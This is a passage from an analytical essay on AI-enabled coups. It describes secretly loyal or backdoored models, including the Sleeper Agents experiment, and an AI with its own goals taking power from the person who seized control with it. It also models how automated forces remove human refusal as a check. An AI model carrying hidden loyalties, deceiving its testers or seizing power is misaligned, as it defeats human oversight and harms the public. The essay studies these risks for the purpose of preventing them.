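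Hidden loyalty in AI systems would benefit the people who build them. The head of an AI company could train a model to serve him secretly while behaving normally in every test. Companies use their models to help develop later ones, so the loyalty could spread from one generation to the next. Military robots running such a model could pass the army's security checks and then turn on the government after deployment.

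The third danger is that a few people in a company or government might keep exclusive access to AI systems that surpass human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. They could build up power for months before anyone else understood what they had. They would not need to control a whole army to stage a coup, since small forces have succeeded while the rest of the army stayed in barracks.

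History supports the premise that plotters have needed accomplices and have sometimes failed for lack of them. Experiments support a small part of the claim that AI systems could be secretly loyal to one person. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But a fixed response to a date is much simpler than serving one person's interests for years, in unforeseen situations and through repeated retraining. No known coup has used AI systems in place of soldiers, and claims about what such systems could do rest on reasoning about AI more capable than today's.

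A commenter on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a person who seizes power without human help must trust the machines completely and would have few people to help control them. If the AI had goals of its own, the plotter would have made it easy for the AI to take power instead. This might deter a cautious plotter, but the public would lose its influence whether the plotter or the AI took power.

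### When refusal stops working

Governments might replace soldiers and police with machines gradually, but a ruler's power could still increase suddenly. Suppose a state has 100 security units of equal size, and a ruler needs 40 of them to carry out an illegal order, so the order fails if at least 61 refuse. The government replaces human units, one for one, with machine units that always obey. When 39 units are machines, the 61 human units can still block the order if they all refuse. Once a 40th is replaced, the ruler can carry out the order without any of them.

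| Machine units | Human units left | Human units the ruler needs | Refusals that would stop the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 61 (61% of those left) |
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 61 (76%) |
| 30 | 70 | 10 | 61 (87%) |
| 39 | 61 | 1 | 61 (100%) |
| 40 | 60 | 0 | No number is enough |

The number of refusals needed stays at 61 while the number of people who could refuse shrinks. Once 40 units are machines, the check is gone, because the 60 human units left are too few even if all of them refuse. Someone who tracked only the share of human soldiers would have no reason to notice that the fortieth machine unit had removed the check.

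Soldiers would probably stop refusing well before that, because refusal is also a coordination game. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, model a coup that succeeds if the share of people who join reaches the regime's strength, θ. Those who join gain b if the coup succeeds and lose k if it fails, and those who stay out get nothing. Each person has slightly different information about θ. If that information is very precise, someone who is undecided has no idea how many others will join, and so treats every turnout from nobody to everybody as equally likely. The chance that turnout reaches θ is then 1 − θ, and joining is worthwhile only if

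(1 − θ) × b > θ × k, or θ < b / (b + k)

The same reasoning applies to soldiers deciding whether to disobey, with θ as the share of human units that must refuse. Suppose each commander values stopping the order twice as much as he fears punishment for a failed refusal (b = 2k). Commanders will then refuse together only if fewer than two-thirds of them can stop the order. With no machine units, the share needed is 61 per cent, and they refuse. With nine machine units, 61 of the 91 human units must refuse, or just over 67 per cent, and they obey. In this example the check disappears at nine machine units instead of 40.

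The number nine depends on invented values, and Baker and colleagues report that laboratory experiments give this kind of model only limited support. Much weaker assumptions are enough for the general point that each replacement makes refusal less likely to work, which gives the remaining soldiers less reason to risk it.

Replacing human soldiers with machines would be much harder to undo than to do. While human units were still strong enough to enforce its decisions, a parliament could order the machines withdrawn. Once they were not, whoever commanded the machines could ignore the parliament. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. That would leave no one who both wanted to reverse the arrangement and was able to.

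Replacing soldiers, police and officials with machines could be a critical juncture even though it would be slow, because control over the machines can change much faster than the machines themselves, and the change can happen in a short, decisive period. A government could spend 20 years building an automated force that answered to several authorities, then make it answer to one person with a single software update during an emergency.

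### Could anything replace the people who refuse?

Machines could also refuse some orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, much as soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders. They fear "AI henchmen", agents that stay loyal to their principals even when the principals commit crimes. They also want governments to use only law-following agents in sensitive posts.

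Machines trained to refuse illegal orders could be better at it than people. They would not fear prison or care which side was winning, so each could refuse without waiting to see whether others would. But copies of one model share its flaws. If the developers had a 90 per cent chance of getting the training right, there would be a 10 per cent chance that every machine would obey an illegal order. Human soldiers are individually less reliable, but they are less likely to all make the same mistake.

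The proposal also requires the machines to recognise an unlawful order even when the person giving it controls much of their information. A plotter could tell them, for example, that the legislators inside a building were terrorists. The proposal further requires that nobody can quietly retrain or replace the machines, and that no second, less scrupulous force is large enough to carry out the order.

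Whether machines would refuse also depends on what the law says. The Moscow plotters had no legal power to remove Gorbachev, so law-following machines would probably have refused to help them. The Chinese constitution in 1989 let the government impose martial law in parts of a city, so machines that followed the letter of the law might well have advanced into Beijing. Hitler gained the power to legislate without parliament through an act that parliament passed in March 1933, with armed stormtroopers in the chamber. A ruler who can change the law first would face no resistance from machines that only obey it, whereas a person like General Xu can still refuse.

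Dividing control among several bodies would protect against a ruler who captured only one of them. A legislature, a court and an army command might each hold a key, with all three keys needed before the machines could act against citizens. If each body had a 10 per cent chance of approving an illegal order, and they decided independently, the chance that all three would approve would be one in a thousand. If one person had appointed the heads of all three, their decisions might not be independent, and the chance could be close to one in ten. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments similarly buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies, so that one hidden loyalty could not affect all of it. This helps only if no single company's machines could win alone, or if the other companies' machines would fight them.

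Because divided control also slows legitimate action, governments have a reason to suspend it in a crisis. Defenders of divided control would then need people willing to stop the suspension, or other machines that would stop it.

After machines had replaced the soldiers, a ruler would still need engineers, chip makers and power workers for some time, and they could go on strike. But they are few, many would not know what their work was for, and a strike would take effect slowly. Suppose a ruler has 100 machine units, needs 40, and without maintenance loses a tenth of the remaining units each month. A complete strike would take nearly nine months to stop him, whereas the army cleared the centre of Beijing in a night. During those months he could stockpile parts, hire replacements or arrest the strikers.

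A supplier who could disable the machines remotely would have much more power than a worker on strike. But that supplier, or anyone who stole its access, would also have a hold over the state's entire armed force. And if AI systems learned to build, repair and supply the machines without human help, even the engineers could no longer resist by refusing to work.

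## How soon could military, police and administrative enforcement be automated?

Enforcing a rule usually means finding someone, deciding what to do about them and then doing it. Computers are already good at finding people, and they increasingly decide cases. They can easily carry out a decision to stop a payment, but arresting someone who fights back is much harder for them. Armies, police forces and government offices will therefore lose their human staff at different rates.

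### What machines do in war

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit or when (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Simple versions have existed for decades. The Phalanx gun on American warships has been able to fire at incoming missiles by itself since about 1980, and Israel's Harpy drone has searched for enemy radars and dived into them since around 1990. Missiles and radars are easy to recognise and hard to mistake for civilians.

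Drones account for about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A pilot still flies most of them by video link. Jamming often cuts the link in the last few hundred metres, so Ukrainian companies have added software that keeps the drone on a target the pilot has chosen. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst who studies Ukraine's use of military AI, reported in 2025 that such software raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, which means a unit needs fewer than two drones per hit on average instead of five to ten.

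People still choose most targets, and they launch, repair and resupply the drones. Infantry still hold the ground. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said that it captured Russian soldiers using only flying drones and ground robots, but people operated the machines remotely. Software is also much worse at telling a soldier from a farmer, or a man surrendering from a man reloading, than at recognising a tank.

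AI has been adopted faster for choosing targets, which needs no new hardware. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that an officer might spend 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. If the officers' figures were right, one person could have checked all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports similar worries at a hearing in Washington that September. When so few people are needed to approve strikes, a commander can more easily find enough who are willing.

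### What American policy requires

International humanitarian law already requires anyone using autonomous weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. It does not explicitly require a person to approve each strike.

The main American policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense at its release that it does not prohibit any particular weapon. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has never been clearly defined, according to Liang (2026), *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. An officer who approves every shot would meet the requirement, but an officer who makes a single decision to send out a swarm might too.

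The Pentagon requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Weapons that fire only at targets an operator has chosen don't need that review. The two kinds may share hardware, since some weapons that could attack unaided need an operator's approval only as a matter of policy. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse the two categories.

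On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. Nearly three weeks after the deadline, Wood and Hamilton's *Winning by the Rules* (2026) still described the existing weapons review as the required one.

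Because the policy is reviewed every year, it can be weakened as easily as corrected. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how he would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' room for judgement. A Senate committee has proposed writing the main requirements into law. Its bill would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and it would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought the prospects for the Senate text were uncertain.

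Wood and Hamilton write that armies gain from retraining a model on fresh battlefield data, but that testing the new version can take longer than building the next one. Even a small change in the data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. A better-worded rule would not solve this problem. They suggest putting legal and military advisers inside the companies that build the models, so that review happens during development.

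Officials do not always follow the Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI either. For an October 2026 report, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says four officials described project requirements that did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

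### Companies that refuse

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered companies selling AI to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of it. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred its models from fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk, a designation intended for suppliers that an enemy might exploit, and Anthropic sued. At about the same time OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that it said kept limits on both uses.

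A company that refuses is in a similar position to General Xu in Beijing, because the government can look for a replacement. Unlike Xu, though, the company may be able to alter or switch off what it has already supplied. NSPM-11 is meant to remove that power. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which American forces depend, and to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the policy. An army has good reason not to depend on a supplier's consent in the middle of a battle, but such a clause, if it works, also removes one of the few ways anyone outside the chain of command could stop an automated force.

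On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. According to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, it is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army has orders to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and machines for breaching obstacles by fiscal year 2028. These dates are for the first units, and most soldiers will still be human when those units arrive.

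### The Geneva talks

States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The UN Secretary-General wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. A group of government experts adopted its report by consensus in September, according to a United Nations transcript. In October, 163 states backed a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate a binding instrument.

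The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The experts will instead spend two years drafting an instrument and recommending whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the way to a binding treaty was "still open" (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

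The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that early bans work, because states prohibited blinding laser weapons before armies used them widely. The comparison is generous, since few generals thought they needed blinding lasers, whereas autonomy solves the jamming problem that armies in Ukraine face every day. The two-year mandate will also expire around the time the US Army hopes to have its first autonomous units.

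The convention covers armed conflict and expressly excludes riots and similar disturbances. Even a strong protocol under it would therefore not stop a government from using autonomous weapons against demonstrators at home, which is the case that matters most for domestic power.

### Cameras that find people for the police

Police forces have automated identification much further than any other task. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. The scans led to 962 arrests, and the force recorded ten false alerts. Officers checked every match and carried out every arrest. In January 2026 the British government planned to increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50.

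Police can use the same technique against dissent. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found photographs of him on social media and detained him in the metro a few days later, apparently with the help of its facial-recognition cameras. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights, but by then Russia had left the Council of Europe and was ignoring the court.

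Laws on police use of facial recognition vary widely. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned police from using it live in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The United States has no general federal law on police facial recognition. Detroit, whose police arrested an innocent man in 2020 after a false match, agreed in a 2024 settlement not to arrest anyone based on a match alone.

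### Does surveillance reduce unrest?

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, is the best-known study of whether surveillance AI helps a government stay in control. They collected records of nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and used a database of world news reports to identify 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020. They compared prefectures, the administrative level below the province, quarter by quarter.

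Local governments bought significantly more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after an episode of unrest, along with more high-resolution cameras. The economists could not judge the technology's effect by comparing later unrest in places that bought a lot and places that bought little, because the heavy buyers were the places with the most unrest. Instead they used the weather, which officials can't control and which sometimes makes people more likely to gather and protest. Weather that encouraged protest produced less unrest in prefectures that had already bought a lot of facial-recognition AI than it did elsewhere.

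The purchases also helped the suppliers. Firms that won these contracts produced about 49 per cent more software products over the following two years, for commercial customers as well as the state, and became more likely to export. If fear of unrest leads a government to fund better tools against it, the arrangement reinforces itself. Capoccia and Kelemen require this kind of self-reinforcement in the aftermath of a critical juncture.

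The evidence that cameras help control unrest is weaker than the evidence on purchasing. A prefecture that buys cameras may also hire more police or censor more news, and either could lower the count of incidents. The weather comparison removes much, but not all, of this problem. The incidents are also mostly local protests against a secure government, so the study does not show that cameras would save a regime whose army was wavering.

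### Why police officers are harder to replace

Surveillance can be automated without automating arrests. In 2025 the US immigration agency, ICE, ordered new software from the data company Palantir to select and track people for deportation. It also hired about 12,000 officers and agents that year, more than doubling its force, because it still needed people to make arrests.

Omdia, a market research company, estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, roughly the number of people ICE recruited. Robots can now run, dance and carry boxes, but their batteries last only a few hours and they handle unfamiliar objects clumsily. A struggling suspect would be among the hardest things for them to handle. Police robots mostly patrol with officers, record video or inspect suspicious packages.

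Even after robots are good enough, automating enforcement will take a large number of them. The United States has roughly 700,000 full-time police officers. If worldwide production of humanoid robots doubled every year from 13,000 in 2025 and none wore out, the total would pass 700,000 in 2030. Companies would want most of them for factories and warehouses.

There are few rules on armed police robots, and cities have made them as cases arose. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives carried by a remote-controlled robot. San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests.

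### Robodebt

Administrative enforcement can be automated without robots, because a benefits office can punish someone by changing a number in its records. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented example of a government automating this badly.

Australians on benefits report their income every two weeks. The tax office knows only what employers paid them over a longer period, often a whole year. From 2015 the government compared the two records to look for overpayments, and in 2016 it automated the process on a large scale. Unless people could show what they had earned each fortnight, the system spread the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights it covered. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She earned A$26,000, which the system would treat as A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights. She would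 appear to have worked while on benefits, and the system would send her a bill.

Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 cases a year, while the automated system sent up to 20,000 notices a week. Officials had known the idea was legally doubtful since 2014, when lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging did not fit the law.

Several people tried to stop the scheme early. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 to warn that the scheme was raising false debts. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that year that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed its practice, and few other people could use the rulings because they were unpublished. If Taylor had refused to work on the cases, the letters would still have gone out.

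The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, days before the Federal Court declared a debt of this kind unlawful in a case brought by Deanna Amato. In May 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million. A court approved a class action settlement in 2021 that added A$112 million in compensation, after finding that the government had unlawfully raised A$1.76 billion in debts against some 433,000 people. A royal commission, which heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debts, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

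Stopping the scheme therefore took about three years from its expansion, or five from the first legal warning, and compensation took nine. A minister could have switched off the software in a day, but officials delayed because they did not want to admit the error. Independent courts and lawyers forced them to admit it, and in a country without those, the scheme might still be running.

Human staff do not always prevent such scandals. In the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, tax officials wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many from immigrant families, for repayments. A risk model helped choose whom to check, but people made the decisions for years, under a harsh reading of the law. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the state was still compensating parents in 2025.

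### Decisions without officials

Governments now automate many routine decisions. Tax agencies match returns against bank and employer records and send bills. The EU's Entry/Exit System, which began in October 2025, replaces passport stamps with fingerprints and facial images, and identifies visitors who have overstayed. Since January 2026 the American health programme Medicare has used AI companies in six states to screen requests for certain treatments, though only a licensed clinician may refuse a request.

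Many laws try to keep a person involved in decisions. The EU's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means, with exceptions that include decisions authorized by national laws containing safeguards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a computer-generated credit score can count as such a decision if a bank relies heavily on it, so having a clerk merely approve the score is not enough. Germany allows fully automated administrative decisions only where a law permits them and an official would have no discretion.

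Rules have tended to loosen since 2025. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most solely automated decisions as long as people can contest them and ask for a human to intervene. The EU has postponed duties on high-risk AI, including AI used in benefits, migration, policing and courts.

Courts have kept human judges more firmly in place. China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI may assist judges but may not decide cases for them. The same year, Britain passed a law that would allow automatic convictions for some minor offences, but only for defendants who plead guilty online and choose this procedure. The limits are far more legal than technical, since a language model can already draft a plausible judgment in seconds.

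### Whose refusal would stop mattering first?

| Field | Finding people or targets | Deciding | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | AI proposes targets in large numbers | People approve, sometimes within seconds | Drones strike, while people launch and supply them and hold ground |
| Police | Cameras match faces to watchlists | Officers and courts | Officers, almost entirely |
| Administration | Software matches records and flags cases | Software in routine cases, officials where the law leaves discretion | Software stops payments and sends bills, while people evict and deport |

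Software spreads faster than robots because another copy costs almost nothing, while every robot has to be built. Automation will therefore probably replace clerks and the people who watch camera feeds first, then many of the soldiers who fire weapons, and last the soldiers and police officers who hold ground, search houses and arrest people.

This sequence could weaken the remaining human check before any soldier loses his job. In the earlier example of 100 security units, the commanders refused together because the share needed to stop the order, 61 per cent, was below their threshold of two-thirds. If surveillance made plotters easier to identify and so doubled the punishment each commander expected, the threshold would fall to one-half, and the commanders would obey even though every unit was still human. The values are invented, but the direction of the effect is not in doubt, because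 soldiers have to talk to each other to plan a refusal.

Administrative power could also replace some uses of physical force. A government that controls bank accounts, benefits and travel documents through software can punish the families of strikers or deserters without sending anyone to their homes, though it would still need people to put down a large crowd that was no longer afraid.

Drones could automate some enforcement sooner than humanoid robots could. Dispersing a crowd takes far less dexterity than arresting people, and drones are already made in large numbers, with Ukraine alone building well over a million in 2024. A ruler with an obedient drone force might be able to keep people off the streets years before he could automate ordinary policing. He would govern badly, since drones cannot investigate a burglary, but he might stay in power.

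Published forecasts put large automated forces in the 2030s. In 2020 General Sir Nick Carter, then head of the British armed forces, suggested that Britain might have an army of 120,000 in the 2030s, including 30,000 robots. General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, guessed in 2024 that a quarter to a third of the American military would be robotic within 10 to 15 years (2034 to 2039). Both estimates were informal. In the example of 100 units, if a quarter were robotic, 81 per cent of the human units would have to refuse an order to stop it, rising to 91 per cent if a third were robotic.

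Forecasts for humanoid robots point to later dates, and they come from banks that advise investors. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2024 that manufacturers would ship about 250,000 humanoids in 2030, nearly all for industry. Morgan Stanley expected in 2025 that adoption would be fairly slow until the mid-2030s and reach about a billion robots by 2050. For paperwork, the Alan Turing Institute in London estimated in 2024 that AI could help automate about 84 per cent of 143 million complex transactions the British government handles each year. It gave no date, and by late 2026 the technology was probably a smaller obstacle than the law and the state of government databases.

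Where a government stations its automated forces may matter more than how large a share of the military they are. The troops sent into Beijing in 1989 were under 7 per cent of the Chinese army. If a government automated only that share and stationed it around the capital, an order to suppress protests there could succeed even if all the soldiers in the provinces were human and willing to refuse, unless they were prepared to march on the city and fight.

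## How does the speed of AI progress change how many such moments there are and how long they last?

The forecasts that put large automated forces in the 2030s assume that software, factories and laws will keep changing at roughly their present pace. If AI sped up its own development, software would change much faster than factories and laws, because a better model can appear within weeks, while a robot factory takes years to build and elections come on fixed dates. The pace of AI research therefore affects how long people have for each decision and which one they face first.

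### What sets the speed?

AI already helps write the programs that train its successors. Progress accelerates only if each gain in AI research produces enough further gains to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ones. Tom Davidson of Forethought and his co-authors measure this with r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles.

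Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, so it takes

2^(1/r) / 2

times as long. If r is above 1, the doublings get faster. The table assumes that the first one takes four months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
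|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | About 18 years |
| 1 | The same | 3 years and 4 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | About 2 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 13 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. A modest difference in r determines whether a change takes two years or most of two decades.

Based on how much past research effort has improved AI algorithms, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that the feedback from automating AI research could overcome diminishing returns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives roughly even odds of an accelerating loop. AI algorithms may also have a lot of room to improve, since by one rough measure language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people do.

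Two practical limits could slow the loop. Training a model from scratch takes months, and testing new algorithms often takes a lot of computing power. Eth and Davidson think researchers could find ways around both.

AI might also improve only part of the process. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing, training would still need half as much as before, so its efficiency would only double. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call a burst of progress like this a growth spurt. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that many people think today's agents pick only the low-hanging fruit.

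Chips could limit progress more than Eth and Davidson expect. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that new algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case, the available chips would limit the gains from better algorithms, so a company with brilliant AI researchers but no new chips would soon stop improving its AI.

### What the evidence of 2026 suggests

AI companies published more about their own research in 2026 than before. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the company previewed its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic also reported that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold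 in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from about $50 in April to about $600 in late August.

These figures show how much the companies use AI, not how much faster their research goes. Eight times as much code may contain far fewer than eight times as many useful ideas. Staff at Anthropic estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a survey by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

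Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large the gain would have to be for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The condition is

r × 6.5 × g > 1

where g is the proportional rise in research productivity from one more point on the index. The 6.5 is the number of points that a model gains when its software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient. They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. Each point would then have to raise productivity by at least 15 per cent.

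They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent a point, which is a fourfold gain compounded over the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 outscores the model that Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. They think the fourfold figure is too high, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough.

That conclusion is sensitive to estimates of algorithmic progress, which vary widely. Keeping their other figures the same gives these thresholds:

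| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Gain in productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (initial training only, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (initial training only) | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold (all improvements, including later training) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. If AI has only doubled productivity, the gain is about 4 per cent per point, which is not enough in any row.

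An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If a fourfold gain came entirely in the last eight points, the recent gain would be 19 per cent a point, above the 15 per cent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has probably been rising. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model to show that AI development can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be fast without self-amplification. In a note for METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's group write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

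Forecasters disagree about how likely a sharp acceleration is. In a 2025 METR pilot study, the median expert put the chance that growth in effective computing would triple by 2029 at 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the lower ones, because even fully automated research accelerates only if the returns to research are high enough.

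### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could produce a century of technological progress in ten years. They assume that ideas get harder to find and that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Under these assumptions, research effort would have to grow 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human research effort, so they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

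Nearly all of this seemingly comfortable margin comes from extra thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse also measure progress as an average across fields, so a century's worth could happen without any in medicine or particle physics. Robots, weapons and spacecraft have to work in the physical world, so they might improve much more slowly than mathematics or software.

To illustrate such a decade, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening between 1925 and 1935. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic test follows about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts seven months. Governments found the UN, the IMF, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union in less than eight months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. His brother Robert, who took part in the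 real negotiations, thought a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks".

If technology advanced faster, people would still think, talk and learn at their usual speed, so history would not simply take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining that technology advanced as it really did but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

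If technology advanced at ten times its normal speed, a five-year negotiation would have to finish in six months to span the same amount of change. If it still took five years, the delegates would sign a text designed for the world as it was before fifty years' worth of normal progress.

| Process | Time it took | Technological change in that time at ten times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifying the enlargement of the UN Security Council | 20 months | 17 years' worth |
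| Stopping Australia's Robodebt scheme after its expansion | About 3 years | 30 years' worth |
| Passing the EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3 years and 3 months | 33 years' worth |
| One US presidential term | 4 years | 40 years' worth |

AI could shorten some of this work by drafting and translating treaties, modeling their effects and helping to check compliance. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI delegates could exchange secrets, reach a deal and then forget everything but the terms, which would remove one common reason for talks to fail.

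Other steps are hard to speed up. Constitutions fix the length of terms of office and often the dates of elections. Dozens of legislatures have to ratify a change to the UN Charter, each on its own timetable. Accused people need time to prepare a defence and to appeal. Officials need years of training, and the faults in some policies appear only after years of use. Rival governments come to trust each other by seeing promises kept, and they have to wait until a promise falls due to see whether it is.

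Legislatures can act within days in an emergency, but they do it by skipping hearings and consultation. Faster AI progress would therefore give more power to people who can decide alone, such as presidents and company heads. Cunningham and colleagues warn that political elites might temporarily gain much more power and use it to capture institutions. Slow bodies could keep their legal powers and still lose influence, because the facts would have changed by the time they voted.

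### A fast takeoff led by software

Suppose r is 2, the first doubling takes four months, and one company is three months ahead of its rivals. Events might then run in this order:

1. **Month 0.** The company's AI systems take over most of its research.
2. **Months 0 to 11.** Software efficiency rises about 32-fold. The company decides who may use its best systems and what they are trained to obey. Outsiders see little more than fast progress.
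3. **Months 11 to 13.** Efficiency rises another 32-fold. The company's lead, which had looked small, becomes very large. Its government has to decide within weeks whether to take control, what to tell other countries and how to respond to threats of sabotage.
4. **Years 1 to 5.** Whoever controls the systems uses them to design weapons and robots, and factories start to build them.
5. **After that.** The same group, or those it allows, sends industry into space.

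This scenario has the same four candidate junctures as any other, but most of them are already decided by the time they arrive. The leader can set the terms of a settlement or do without one, the new robots obey whoever ordered them, and space goes to whoever has the industrial capacity. Only choices made in the first year, about access to the models, their security and their training, could easily have changed what followed.

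Those choices also overlap, so the same few officials would have to make them all at once. If a government opened a six-month negotiation in month seven, software efficiency would be about four times its starting level when the talks began and several hundred times when they ended.

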